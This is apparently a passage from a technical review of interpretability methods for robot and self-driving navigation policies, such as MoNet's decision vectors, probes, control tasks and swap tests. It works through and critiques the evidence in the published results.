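The results are good for two of the three robots. Randomising the steps that DEFT picked changed the reward 4.13 and 3.15 times as much as randomising steps chosen at random. For the third robot, the ratio was only 1.28.

The visual half is weaker because its maps explain networks that imitate the robots. Wang and colleagues couldn't compute gradients for the commercial language models, so they trained four simpler networks to imitate each robot and averaged the networks' integrated gradients. Like the attention branch that Maruyama and colleagues trained, these networks may predict the right moves from different evidence. Wang's group tested the maps on the robots themselves by restoring or blurring the quarter of the pixels that the maps ranked highest and counting how often the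 robot still chose its original move.

| Robot | Only the top quarter restored | Top quarter blurred | Correlation of map with effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| NavGPT | 75% | 76% | 0.013 |
| MapGPT | 70% | 69% | 0.069 |
| NavGPT-2 | 78% | 75% | 0.001 |

The first two columns are almost equal, whereas the first would be high and the second low if the maps had found the decisive evidence. NavGPT kept to its original move slightly more often without the pixels the maps marked as crucial than with only those pixels. The last column correlates the map's scores for random sets of pixels with the effect of masking them. Wang and colleagues stress that these correlations are positive, while several rival methods have negative ones, but they are so close to zero that the maps explain almost none of the effect.

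NavGPT and MapGPT often take different routes when they repeat the same task with the same images, so some of their choices would change even without masking. A third condition with unaltered images would show how often this happens. Without it, the results from the other two conditions are hard to interpret.

People nevertheless liked the explanations. In a study with 20 participants, they identified the cause of a navigation failure in 64 per cent of trials with DEFT and 30 per cent with a combination of two older methods. The improvement may come more from knowing when the failure happened than from the maps. If a staircase is in view, for example, knowing that the fifth step went wrong is nearly enough to identify the cause.

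## Latent decision vectors and how they are decoded

A saliency map can highlight a staircase without showing whether the robot is about to climb it or walk past. To find out what a policy is about to do, researchers look for a latent decision vector, a latent vector between perception and control that is meant to encode the choice of manoeuvre. They then train a decoder, usually a simple classifier, to turn the vector into a label such as "left turn". The trained network may use a layer for something else even if its designer calls it a decision layer.

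### Perception, command, decision and action

Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a road with one lane in each direction.

| Quantity | Example |
|---|---|
| Perception feature | Cyclist 20 metres ahead, oncoming lane clear |
| Command from outside | Go straight on |
| Decision | Overtake the cyclist |
| Action | 1/r = −0.002 on this frame |

The command comes from a passenger or a route planner, and "go straight on" allows the car either to overtake the cyclist or to wait behind. The action changes from frame to frame as the car steers left to pull out, drives straight, and then steers right to return to its lane, but the decision to overtake stays the same.

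In a real network these categories overlap. The network computes its decision vector from perception features and the command, so the vector can't contain information that they lack. A powerful enough decoder could therefore find "overtake" in the perception features too. But a decision vector can arrange the information more conveniently. Frames should have similar vectors if they call for the same manoeuvre and different vectors if they don't, regardless of how alike the frames look.

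A supposed decision vector may also be just a copy of the command. One way to check is to send a "turn left" command while the car is in a tunnel with no exits. A vector that encodes the decision should stay at "straight on" until there is a left turn to take, rather than change at once as a copy would.

### How MoNet computes its decision vector

MoNet, the network that Seong and Shim built to drive a small car through corridors, is a good case to follow in full because its designers set aside one vector for the decision. Its observation o consists of a camera image and a small map, centred on the car, with the planned route highlighted. Three modules process it in turn:

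- Perception: zᵖ = P(o)
- Planning: hᵈ = Q(zᵖ)
- Control: a = R(zᵖ, hᵈ)

The vector zᵖ joins two lists of numbers. One holds image features from the attention layer behind MoNet's saliency maps, and the other holds 64 features from the route map. The planning module is a second small transformer, which turns zᵖ into the decision vector hᵈ. The control module then computes the command in three steps:

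x = MLP_pre(zᵖ)

m = FC(x) + hᵈ

a = tanh(MLP_post(m))

MLP_pre and MLP_post are short stacks of fully connected layers, and FC is a single linear layer. The final tanh keeps the steering and throttle between −1 and 1.

Suppose each list had only one number and MLP_post left it unchanged. If FC(x) is 0.1, then hᵈ = 0 gives a steering command of tanh(0.1) = 0.10, which is almost straight. With hᵈ = −0.6, the command becomes tanh(−0.5) = −0.46, a firm left turn. FC(x) is meant to handle the details of keeping the car on course, while hᵈ shifts the result towards a manoeuvre.

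### Grouping decisions without labels

MoNet learns mainly by imitation. Its loss is the absolute error in steering plus a weighted absolute error in throttle, compared with a human driver's commands. Nothing in this loss encourages hᵈ to form tidy groups, so Seong and Shim added a contrastive loss, which compares two frames, i and j, from the same training batch:

- 1 − cos(hᵢ, hⱼ), if cos(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ κ
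- max(0, cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)), if cos(zᵢ, zⱼ) < κ

Here h and z stand for hᵈ and zᵖ, and κ is a threshold set to 0.5. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose two frames have decision vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine is 0.6. If the frames' perceptual similarity is 0.8, they count as similar, and training reduces the loss of 0.4 by turning the vectors towards each other. If their perceptual similarity is only 0.2, the loss is 0.6, and training turns the vectors apart until they are at right angles. At wider angles the cosine is negative and the loss stays at 0, so training doesn't separate them further.

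Training does not require frames to be labeled with maneuvers such as left turns, because the perception features determine which pairs should match. This assumes that similar scenes require similar decisions, which is plausible for most of a drive but weakest at junctions, where the same view can require opposite turns.

MoNet can use the route map to tell such frames apart, but the map may have too little effect on the cosine similarity. If the image features are (1, 0) in both frames, and the route features are (1, 0) for a left turn and (0, 1) for a right turn, the full vectors are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1). Their cosine is exactly 0.5, so the frames count as similar by the rule above, and the contrastive loss pulls the left-turn and right-turn decisions together. Avoiding this would require route features that differ by more than a right angle or have larger values than the image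 features.

The imitation loss has the opposite effect, because the human driver steered left in one frame and right in the other. It also has far more weight, since MoNet multiplies the contrastive loss by only 0.0005 before adding it. The contrastive loss can also wrongly separate the decisions for two left turns if the corridors look so different that the pair falls below the threshold.

### From a vector to a probability

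After training, MoNet's decision vectors hᵈ may form groups, but these groups are unlabelled. A cluster of similar vectors could represent left turns or dark corridors. The decoder therefore needs labels, which MoNet's training did not use. Engineers run the trained network on sample frames from each manoeuvre, save the decision vectors, and label them. MoNet's weights stay fixed, so the decoding is post-hoc.

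The decoder has one linear support vector machine (SVM) for each manoeuvre k, which separates it from all the others. It computes

f_k = w_k · hᵈ + b_k

A positive value places the frame on the manoeuvre's side of a flat boundary. To find w and b for one manoeuvre, the fitting program minimises

½ w·w + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢfᵢ)²

where yᵢ is +1 for frames of that manoeuvre and −1 for the rest, and the constant C sets how much mistakes matter. With C = 1, a left-turn frame adds nothing to the left-turn classifier's loss if f is 1.3, adds 0.36 if f is 0.4, and adds 2.25 if f is −0.5. Keeping w small leaves as wide a gap as possible between the boundary and the nearest frames.

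The value of f is not a probability, so a calibration step converts it with a logistic curve:

P_k = 1 / (1 + exp(E_k f_k + F_k))

The program fits E_k and F_k separately for each manoeuvre, using labelled samples. In the following invented example, the robot is near a junction, and E = −2 and F = 0 for all four classifiers.

| Manoeuvre | f | Calibrated score | Score divided by total |
|---|---|---|---|
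| Straight | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Left turn | 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Right turn | −1.5 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Collision avoidance | −1.0 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The calibrated scores add up to 1.77. They don't have to add up to 1, because each comes from a separate yes-or-no classifier, so two classifiers can give high scores on the same frame.

### Entropy as a measure of uncertainty

Seong and Shim use the entropy of the scores to measure how uncertain the decision is:

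H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Entropy is 0 when one manoeuvre has a probability of 1 and highest when all are equally likely. With four manoeuvres, the maximum is 2 bits using a base-2 logarithm, or 1.39 nats using the natural logarithm. In the example above, dividing the calibrated scores by their total before applying the formula gives an entropy of 1.44 bits, or 1.00 nats. Without this normalisation, the formula gives 1.09 bits.

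On a recorded drive, MoNet's entropy rose above 1.0 whenever the robot had to change what it was doing, for example when it approached an intersection or an obstacle. The paper gives no unit, but it describes these values as mid-level on a plot whose scale runs to 2, which suggests bits. Two equally likely manoeuvres, with the others ruled out, would give an entropy of 1 bit. In nats, a value of 1.0 would be 72 per cent of the maximum and would require at least three manoeuvres to have nonzero probability.

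This entropy measures how well a frame fits the engineers' labels. MoNet computes a single command for each frame whatever the entropy is, and a decision vector typical of straight driving would have low entropy even if the model were steering into a wall. Normalising the classifiers' scores also hides whether a frame resembles none of the known manoeuvres or all of them. The entropy is 2 bits, its maximum, whether all four classifiers give a score of 0.02 or all give 0.9.

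Seong and Shim suggest that the entropy can indicate the policy's confidence before the robot acts. Advani, Hogale and Kumar's results in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) are a reason for caution. They trained small classifiers to predict when the driving planner VAD would make a large error. They scored each classifier by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing would score 0.5.

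A classifier that used VAD's 512-number planning vector scored 0.868 at predicting when the planned path would be more than 2 metres from the human driver's on average. A classifier that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned trajectory, which are all available without looking inside the network, scored 0.924. Adding the planning vector to these inputs did not improve the score (0.917).

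Advani and colleagues also predicted when the planned path would end up pointing more than 10 degrees away from the human's. The driving command alone scored 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On strongly curved paths, all the classifiers performed close to chance. MoNet's entropy also rises at intersections and obstacles, where most failures probably occur. Even a strong overall correlation between entropy and failure would therefore prove little unless it also held among turns alone.

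### How well MoNet's decisions separate

Seong and Shim recorded two hours of human driving in two indoor environments, which gave 88,326 frames paired with driving commands. They used 80 per cent for training and the rest for validation. They tested the robot in one of these environments, so its corridors were already in the data, although some of the obstacle arrangements were new.

The separation between manoeuvres was measured using 567 decision vectors sampled from five classes: driving straight, going straight through an intersection, turning left, turning right and avoiding a collision. The average cosine similarities between every pair of classes, and within each class, form a 5 × 5 matrix. The measure of separation is the sum of the matrix's diagonal after applying softmax to each row.

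If the vectors are no more similar within a class than between classes, every entry is 0.2 and the score is 1.0, which is chance level. If all the vectors in a class point the same way, at right angles to those of every other class, each diagonal entry is e/(e + 4) = 0.405 and the score is 2.02. The corresponding maximum for four classes is 1.90.

The baseline in the next table, ViTNet, is a similar network without the planning module.

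| Vector | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| MoNet's hᵈ, trained without the contrastive loss | 1.00 |
| ViTNet's control features | 1.15 |
| ViTNet's perception features | 1.37 |
| MoNet's hᵈ | 1.47 |
| MoNet's hᵈ in a variant that multiplies instead of adding | 1.58 |

The paper describes MoNet's score as 7 to 28 per cent higher than the baseline's. These percentages understate the difference because chance is 1.0 rather than 0. Measured from chance, MoNet's score is 27 per cent higher than that of the perception features and about three times that of the control features. But an earlier version of the paper gave the baseline's scores as 1.32 and 1.13, so the score for the perception features changed between versions by half of MoNet's lead over them.

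A score of 1.47 is also a little less than halfway from chance to perfect grouping. The overlap between the two kinds of straight driving can't fully explain the shortfall, because the score would still be 1.86 if they were identical and everything else were perfect. The remaining classes must therefore overlap too, or vary a good deal internally. The comparison also favours MoNet, because its contrastive loss trains the same cosines that the score measures.

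Without the contrastive loss, the score fell to chance while the error in the driving commands hardly changed, probably because the control module also receives zᵖ directly and can compute the command from it. The imitation loss then does little to make hᵈ vary, and a constant vector does no harm because the surrounding layers can compensate for it.

hᵈ may still have contained information about the manoeuvre despite the collapse. Suppose it is (10, 0.1) for left turns and (10, −0.1) for right turns. The cosine between them is 0.9998, so they would be almost indistinguishable by similarity score, but a linear classifier could separate them perfectly by the sign of the second number. Fitting the SVMs to this version of MoNet would have shown whether the contrastive loss creates the information or only makes it easier to see.

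Multiplying by hᵈ gave the highest score, but Seong and Shim chose to add it after inspecting the similarity matrices, because addition distinguished the main manoeuvres more clearly. This choice is reasonable, since the score is a sum over the diagonal and can rise when one class becomes very distinct even if two others remain confused with each other. However, they selected the design partly by eye, using the same kind of evidence that they present for its success.

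### Labels chosen after the clusters

The matrix and a two-dimensional plot of the vectors showed that driving along a corridor and going straight through an intersection involved similar decisions. Seong and Shim merged the two into one "straight" class and refitted the SVMs, which left four manoeuvres. They present it as an advantage that engineers can change the labels without retraining the network.

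Merging intersection crossing with corridor following makes sense if the aim is to predict steering. But the difference matters to a safety engineer, because someone may come out of a side passage. Merging classes that the vectors don't separate also makes the decoder look more accurate than it would with labels fixed in advance. A fairer test would fix the labels before looking at the clusters, or choose them on one set of drives and measure accuracy on another.

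As the robot approached an intersection, the decoder also gave high scores to both "straight" and the coming turn, a combination that nobody had labelled. Seong and Shim suggest that the method can uncover behaviours that engineers haven't identified. This may be right, but a simpler explanation is that hᵈ moves gradually from the straight cluster to the turning cluster and passes through a region where both classifiers give high scores. If the network represents the approach as a separate manoeuvre, those frames should form a compact cluster, and hᵈ should stay in it for a while before the robot turns.

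The route map raises a further doubt about the turning labels, because the planning module might be repeating what the map shows. The map is centred on the car and shows the junctions and the planned path, so in principle it could be enough to determine whether to go straight, left or right, and when. Collision avoidance is better evidence of a decision, because the boxes in the corridor were placed at random, so the route map can't show where they are.

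### The real-world trials

Each network drove 16 episodes on the real robot. Seong and Shim divided these into 143 driving tasks and counted the successes.

| Task | MoNet | ViTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 76 of 76 | 76 of 76 |
| Straight through an intersection | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Left turn | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Right turn | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Collision avoidance | 18 of 19 | 17 of 19 |

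MoNet's only failure was a light touch against a wall. Most of the tasks were so easy that neither network failed. The difference between the two comes from four trials, three of which were right turns.

Eight right turns per network are too few to establish much. If the 16 results were shuffled at random between the two networks, ViTNet would get all three failures one time in ten. A policy that succeeds on only 70 per cent of right turns would still complete eight in a row about 6 per cent of the time. Repeated turns in one building also aren't fully independent, since a single awkward corner could cause several failures.

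The trials also don't test the decoder. MoNet has an extra transformer as well as a contrastive loss, and either could have improved its driving without making hᵈ a faithful record of its decisions.

### Commands and decisions in newer policies

Several policies from 2025 and 2026 have vectors that play a similar role. In the single-camera planner from *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, one vector of 384 numbers initially combines the route command with the car's past motion. Four transformer blocks update it with information from the image, and the planner uses the result to propose and score 50 trajectories.

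The researchers used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite this vector as a combination of learned features, then grouped the features that tended to be active together. They found four groups without using any labels. Assigning each scene to its most active group recovered the route command with 98.3 per cent accuracy.

This result is less impressive because the planner receives the command as an input and most scenes were straight driving. The accuracy was 99.8 per cent for straight scenes, 92.9 per cent for left turns and 86.4 per cent for right turns, which implies that straight scenes made up roughly 78 to 89 per cent of the total. Always guessing "straight" would have been right that often, and the groups improved on it by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Two of the groups did separate slow from fast straight driving, which the command doesn't specify, but the planner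 also receives the car's past speed.

The group then ran a version of the tunnel test, combining each of 9,000 images with three commands and two motion histories. They measured how much of the variation in the features came from each input. The command, past motion and their combination accounted for 67 per cent, so most of the variation didn't depend on the image. Effects that depended on both the command and the image accounted for 11.6 per cent. A copy of the command would have no such effects, so the vector does more than repeat the command. These shares would change with different commands and histories.

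ORION, a vision-language-action model, avoids part of this problem because its language model never receives the route command. Its plan passes through a single "planning token" of 4,096 numbers. *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (Babu, Coors and colleagues, 2026) examined this token after each of the model's 32 layers. After the first layer, a linear probe could already identify which of six commands applied, with 97.7 per cent accuracy (chance is 16.7 per cent). Presumably the model infers the command from the scene, for example from the lane the car is in.

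Babu and colleagues note that the accuracy may be inflated, because frames from the same route could appear in both the training and the test data for the probe. They also passed the token from each layer to ORION's planner. With the first layer's token, the planner's trajectory was no better than with the unprocessed token, and the average error reached its minimum of 2.11 metres only with the last layer's token. A separately trained decoder did much better with the first layer's token, so the information was present early but not yet in the form that the planner requires.

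ORION's planner produces a candidate trajectory for each driving mode, and in these tests the true command, supplied from outside, selected which one the car followed. Even the final token therefore doesn't determine the manoeuvre by itself. A probe that reads "left" from the token shows the manoeuvre suggested by the scene, not necessarily the one the car makes.

### Decoding with trajectories or named manoeuvres

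Some policies don't use manoeuvre labels. In *Auto-JEPA*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) first trained one network to compress recorded trajectories into latent vectors. They then trained a second network that uses camera frames, past positions and the route command to predict the latent vectors of the trajectory the human driver followed next. They call this prediction a driving intent, and it consists of eight vectors of 1,024 numbers, one vector for each future time step.

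Their training also uses cosine similarity and a contrastive loss, but with a different rule from MoNet's. Each predicted intent should match the latent vector of its own future trajectory, and the trajectories of all other scenes in the batch count as mismatches, even those with the same manoeuvre. The aim is to tell individual trajectories apart, so the loss does not require left turns to form a single cluster.

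To decode an intent vector, Auto-JEPA finds the 300 most similar trajectories in a memory of 110,335 recorded ones. An engineer can plot these and see whether they turn left, slow down or differ from one another, which conveys more than a single label. The drawback is that the vector is nearly the action itself, since it encodes the shape and timing of a particular path. The vector also doesn't fully determine the final choice, because a separate module uses the scene again to pick one of the 300 trajectories. If the candidates include both stopping and passing, that module selects between them.

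Auto-JEPA also measured how much the intent depends on vehicles and other moving road users. Covering them in the image changed the intent 2.97 times as much on average as covering random areas of the same size. Covering the road users had the larger effect in 71.1 per cent of scenes. As with SPHINX's heatmaps, random areas are an easy baseline to beat.

Clusters among such latent vectors can be misleading. The planner in *LAP* (2025) encodes trajectories as latent vectors. The paper automatically clusters the trajectories into ten groups, treats the groups as intents, and finds that trajectories from the same group have nearby latent vectors. We would expect this from any reasonable encoder, since both the groups and the vectors come from the trajectories. The result shows that the vectors preserve the broad shape of a path, but not that they represent a choice between alternatives.

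*ManeuverFlow* (2026) also derives its categories from recorded driving, but uses them directly in planning. It divides human trajectories into families by their displacement, average heading and change in speed. It then computes a latent vector, the "manoeuvre query", from the scene and passes it through a softmax to produce a weight for each family. These weights determine how many candidate trajectories come from each family. With 50 candidates, weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would mean about 35, 10 and 5. No post-hoc decoder is necessary, though someone still has to inspect and name each family.

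Other methods name the decisions during training. *LAD-Drive* (2026) trains a decoder inside the policy to turn a language model's hidden state of 4,096 numbers into probabilities for six manoeuvres: following the lane, going straight, turning left or right, and changing lane to the left or right. The trajectory planner then receives these probabilities. They come from a softmax and add up to 1, so their entropy needs no correction, but "straight" and "left" can't both score above 0.5 as they could in MoNet. This method also needs a manoeuvre label for every training example, a requirement that MoNet's contrastive loss was designed to avoid.

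In *Commit2Drive* (2026), the language model outputs its decision in words, and a table called the Maneuver Bank converts them into a description of the motion, including a speed profile. The conversion doesn't use the language model's hidden state, so two scenes with the same decision and settings get the same entry. An engineer can read the decision without a probe. The trajectory module still has to learn to follow the decision, so *Commit2Drive* adds loss terms to train it to do so.

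## Whether the policy uses what can be decoded from it

When a probe reads a manoeuvre from a latent vector h, it is tempting to conclude that h drives the action. But the probe's success may have other explanations:

- The probe may have learned the task itself. A linear classifier with 4,096 inputs, the size of ORION's planning token, can almost always fit any labels on 4,000 frames, even random ones. Its accuracy on those frames says nothing about the policy.
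- The probe may read a feature of the scene that accompanies the manoeuvre. In a corridor, an opening in the left-hand wall comes before every left turn. A probe that detects openings will score well until the robot has to drive straight past one.
- The policy may never use the information. A probe could probably tell concrete from asphalt using a driving policy's early layers, but the car may drive the same way on both.

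Better tests of the probe can address memorised labels and, to some extent, accompanying features, but only an intervention can show whether the policy uses the decoded information.

### MoNet's causal claim

Seong and Shim write that in MoNet "latent decision-making is the causal process leading to robot control". The architecture permits this, since the control module adds the decision vector hᵈ to its own features. But the module's direct input, zᵖ, includes the planned route, so the module could compute a left turn without using hᵈ.

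Training doesn't force the control module to rely on hᵈ either. The contrastive loss adjusts only the perception and planning modules, so it can make hᵈ easy to decode even if the control module gives it hardly any weight. Only the imitation loss rewards using hᵈ, but a network that steers correctly through the direct path satisfies that loss just as well.

One of the paper's variants has a planning module that passes its input on unchanged, so the module makes no decision. Its "decision vector" still scored 1.29 for the separation of manoeuvres, compared with 1.47 for MoNet and 1.0 for chance. About 60 per cent of MoNet's separation above chance therefore appeared without any planning computation.

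The paper reports no experiment that swaps or removes hᵈ in a trained network, so the claim that hᵈ affects MoNet's driving remains untested. The variants' similar driving errors don't show that MoNet ignores hᵈ, because each variant learned its own weights, and a network trained without a planner can learn another way to turn.

### A toy policy and a swap test

A small example shows how far decoding and use can come apart. Let

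steering = tanh(u + h)

where u comes from the direct path, h is the supposed decision, and positive values steer left. On left turns u = 0.9 and h = +0.1, and on right turns u = −0.9 and h = −0.1. A probe that checks the sign of h identifies every turn correctly.

| u taken from | h taken from | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn | Left turn | 0.76 |
| Left turn | Right turn | 0.66 |
| Right turn | Left turn | −0.66 |
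| Right turn | Right turn | −0.76 |

Replacing h in the left turn with h from a right turn only reduces the steering from 0.76 to 0.66, so the car still turns left. Replacing u in the same way reverses the steering. h therefore contributes very little to the turn, even though the probe is perfectly accurate.

The same experiment would settle the matter for MoNet. Its planning and control modules are separate, so an engineer can give them different routes:

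1. Choose a junction where the robot could turn either way. From one camera image, compute zᵖ once with a left-hand route and once with a right-hand route.
2. Compute the normal steering for each route, a_left and a_right.
3. Give the planning module the right-hand route and the control module the left-hand one. Call the resulting steering a_swap.
4. Calculate the share of the difference that hᵈ accounts for: (a_left − a_swap) / (a_left − a_right).
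5. Repeat the test with the two modules' routes exchanged.
6. As a control, insert an hᵈ from a left turn at another junction, which should change the steering very little.
7. Let the robot drive through the junction with the mismatched routes and see which way it goes.

In the toy policy, the share is 0.10/1.52, or between 6 and 7 per cent. Measured before the tanh, it is 10 per cent. Both are worth calculating, because saturation can hide a real contribution.

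| Result of swapping hᵈ | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The robot turns right | hᵈ decides between the two turns, as Seong and Shim claim |
| The steering moves part of the way to the right | hᵈ and the direct path share the decision |
| The steering hardly changes, but changing the control module's route reverses it | The direct path decides, and the decoder reads a vector with little influence |
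| The robot stops, wobbles or hits a wall | hᵈ affects control, but the network may simply be reacting to a combination it never met in training |

Collision avoidance needs a more careful test because that label covers swerves to both sides. An hᵈ from a leftward swerve should make the robot swerve left in an empty corridor. If it swerves right, the decoder's label is correct but too broad to describe what the vector does.

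### Controls for the probe

A swap requires access to the running network, whereas the probe can be checked with nothing more than saved vectors. The standard check comes from work on language models. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang give each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and train a second probe to predict these labels. The label has nothing to do with the word's meaning or grammar, so the second probe has to memorise it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure as

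selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

For a navigation policy, places can take the role of words. Suppose a robot drives repeatedly past 20 junctions, and each junction gets a random label. If a probe scores 96 per cent on real manoeuvres and 90 per cent on the random labels, its selectivity is only 6 points, and it may have memorised what usually happens at each junction. If it scores only 40 per cent on the random labels, memorising junctions can't explain most of its accuracy on real manoeuvres. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy, which supports MoNet's choice of a linear decoder.

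Giving each place a fixed random label is a crude control, because the turn taken at a junction can be left on one drive and right on the next. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the same objection about language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same control label. The control task may therefore be much easier than the real one.

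*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adds a control that avoids this problem by shuffling the real labels among hidden states at the same position in a text. Each position keeps its success rate, so a probe can't beat the control by knowing the position alone. All 50 of the paper's main probes beat the control, by an average of 0.28 for one language model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

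If a robot turned left at a junction on 12 drives and right on 8, the same control would shuffle the 20 labels among those drives. A probe that can decode only the location can reach 60 per cent accuracy by always predicting "left", with or without the shuffle. Any higher accuracy must come from something that differs between drives. In MoNet, this could be the route map rather than a decision, so the probe may pass this control by decoding a copy of the command.

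Low selectivity is also hard to interpret because selectivity depends on the vector as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on control labels fell substantially when the probes were applied to a language model with random weights. If a navigation policy represents places in detail, even a simple probe could easily learn random place labels from it.

Testing on new routes is a more direct check, and it prevents the overlap between training and test frames that may have inflated the ORION results. Each route, and preferably each building, should be used only for training or only for testing. Seong and Shim report neither control labels nor their decoder's accuracy on separate drives.

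Testing on new routes doesn't separate a manoeuvre from features that accompany it everywhere, such as an opening in the wall before a turn. The test set needs cases where the feature appears without the manoeuvre, such as driving straight past an opening.

### What indoor navigation agents encode

Another baseline is an untrained network. If a probe works equally well on it, then learning to navigate didn't create the information. In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) used this baseline on agents that move through simulated rooms, then removed parts of the agents' memory to see which parts the agents needed.

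The group trained two agents to find a named object, such as a bowl, and two to reach a point, with a sensor giving its distance and direction. In each pair, one agent had a vision network already trained on photographs and the other learned vision from scratch. Each agent had a memory of 512 numbers, called units, and chose its action from weighted sums of them.

The agents and their untrained counterparts all followed the same routes, which a person had chosen to include collisions and repeat visits. This made the comparison fair, although the agents would not have taken these routes themselves. The group then trained gradient-boosted trees, a non-linear probe, on 59 episodes to predict facts about the scene from the 512 units, and tested them on 42 episodes in other rooms.

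The better object-finding agent found its target in 46 per cent of episodes. The probe could predict whether the space directly ahead was free much better from this trained agent than from the untrained networks, with a score of 0.75 (guessing gives 0.5). It could also predict whether the target was in view and whether the agent had visited a location before.

Probes could predict free space even from the untrained networks of the point-seeking agents. The position sensor partly explains this. If the distance to the target has just changed, the agent must have moved, so the space behind it is free. When the group replaced the sensor's readings with noise, training still didn't improve the probes' predictions for the agent with ready-made vision, but it did for the agent that learned vision from scratch.

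Dwivedi and colleagues then ranked the units by how much each contributed to a probe's predictions. This ranking describes only the probe, so they tested whether the agent used the highest-ranked units by fixing them at their average values while it ran.

| Agent | Units removed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Object-finding | 10 units for target visibility | Much less efficient routes |
| Object-finding | Units for free space ahead | Less efficient routes, but slightly more successes |
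| Object-finding | 50 random units | Little change |
| Point-seeking | 50 units for free space ahead | Almost no change |
| Point-seeking | 50 units for distance from the start | Success fell almost to zero |

The target-visibility result is good evidence that the policy uses this information, because removing 10 selected units did more harm than removing 50 random ones. The last row shows that the point-seeking agent needed the removed units, but the probe's label for them was misleading, so the result doesn't show that the agent depends on knowing how far it has come. Of those 50 units, 6 were also among the top units for distance to the target, and removing just these 6 caused a drastic drop.

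### When removal fails to remove

The null result for free space is ambiguous because removing 50 of the 512 units leaves 462 that may still carry the same information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) examines this problem in small sequence models on tasks such as tracking whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even.

A common test deletes the direction in h that a probe uses and measures how much worse the model performs. Suppose the network stores a manoeuvre y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that number gives (0, y). The old probe stops working, but a new one can read y from the second number. The action changes if the later layers use only the first number, and stays the same if they use only the second. Since y is still in h either way, the test can't show whether the network could perform well without y.

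Jiang trained new probes after such deletions, and they recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. A more thorough method repeatedly trains a probe and deletes its direction until no linear probe beats chance. Deleting many directions does damage whatever they encode, so the control is to delete an equal number of random directions.

On the odd-or-even task and a related one, deleting a single direction had reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9 per cent. Repeated deletions removed between 78 and 98 per cent of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of model and task, while random deletions removed less than 4 per cent. The models therefore needed information that had seemed unused after a single deletion. In one training run, however, the answer was no longer linearly decodable after 23 deletions, but the model still performed the task perfectly well. The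 information may have survived in a non-linear form.

A layer's probe accuracy was also a poor guide to its importance. In one language model adapted to tracking nested brackets, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, at 99 per cent, but deleting the probe's direction at that layer lowered performance by less than 1 percentage point. The same kind of deletion at layer 19 lowered it by 46 points. An engineer who used probe accuracy to choose the "decision layer" of a driving policy could easily choose the wrong one.

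These models don't navigate, and the results varied a lot between training runs. But the check takes only one extra probe. Running it on the point-seeking agent would show whether removing 50 units removed the information about free space at all. The swap test for MoNet avoids the problem because it replaces all of hᵈ.

### The memory of a real robot

Janny and colleagues used both probes and interventions to study a fast-moving indoor robot over 262 episodes in a real building. The agent trained for 500 million steps in a simulator that imitated the robot's delayed, gradual changes of speed. On the real robot, it reached its goal in 92.5 per cent of runs, averaged over four sets of 20. A similar agent trained with instant changes of speed did so in 10 per cent.

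The agent's memory is a vector of 1,024 numbers, which it updates three times a second from camera images, distance scans, its estimated position and speed, the goal, and its previous command. It chooses its next command from this memory alone, unlike MoNet, which also has a direct path from input to command. The command therefore depends on the memory as a whole, but we don't yet know which of the memory's contents affect it.

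The policy chooses among 28 commands using 28 weighted sums of the 1,024 numbers in its memory. At least 996 independent directions in the memory therefore have no effect on the current command. A probe can also read from these directions, so it may decode information that the policy does not use to choose the current command. That information may still affect later commands when the memory updates.

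The group trained probes to predict the robot's position and heading at each of the next 20 steps, about six seconds. The training data came from 500,000 simulated episodes, and these are the errors in buildings that the agent and probes had not seen:

| Probe | Position error |
|---|---|
| Linear, from the memory alone | 0.77 m |
| The agent's own memory update, run forward without new observations | 0.56 m |
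| Linear, with the goal and a later command added | 0.44 m |

The most accurate probe has an unfair advantage. Its extra input, which the paper calls the "previous action", is the command just before the predicted position. To predict step 20, the probe receives the command from step 19, which the robot had not yet chosen when it formed the memory. The version that runs the memory forward needs another trained network to replace the missing observations, and that network may do some of the predicting.

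The plain linear probe therefore gives the cleanest evidence. Its error of 0.77 metres is fairly small for a robot that can travel about 6 metres in that time. The group argues that such accuracy requires both a learned model of the robot's motion and a plan in memory. But the memory also receives the current speed and the goal, which would be enough to predict the path well along a straight corridor. The paper doesn't compare the probe with a simple forecast from speed and goal, or with an untrained network. In the plotted examples, some predicted paths change direction where the real ones do, which is better evidence of a short-range plan.

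Another probe reconstructed a map of free and occupied space in a 3-metre square around the robot. The group trained it in simulation, but its maps matched the real building well, including doors and glass walls. This extends the finding by Dwivedi and colleagues that a navigation agent's memory contains information about free space. Dwivedi and colleagues also found this information in untrained point-seeking networks, so the map alone doesn't show what training added.

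The evidence for longer plans comes from the value function, which estimates total future reward. In one episode, people were blocking a doorway, and the robot tried another route that led to glass panels. The value fell below zero there, then rose sharply as soon as the robot turned back.

The reward includes about one point per metre of progress and 2.5 points for arriving, so a robot certain to arrive has a higher value far from the goal than beside it. This means a high value isn't a simple measure of confidence. The sudden rise is still informative, because the robot had hardly moved and the remaining distance can't explain it. However, this is one episode, and the value function is a decoder produced as a by-product of training, which plays no part in choosing commands once training has finished.

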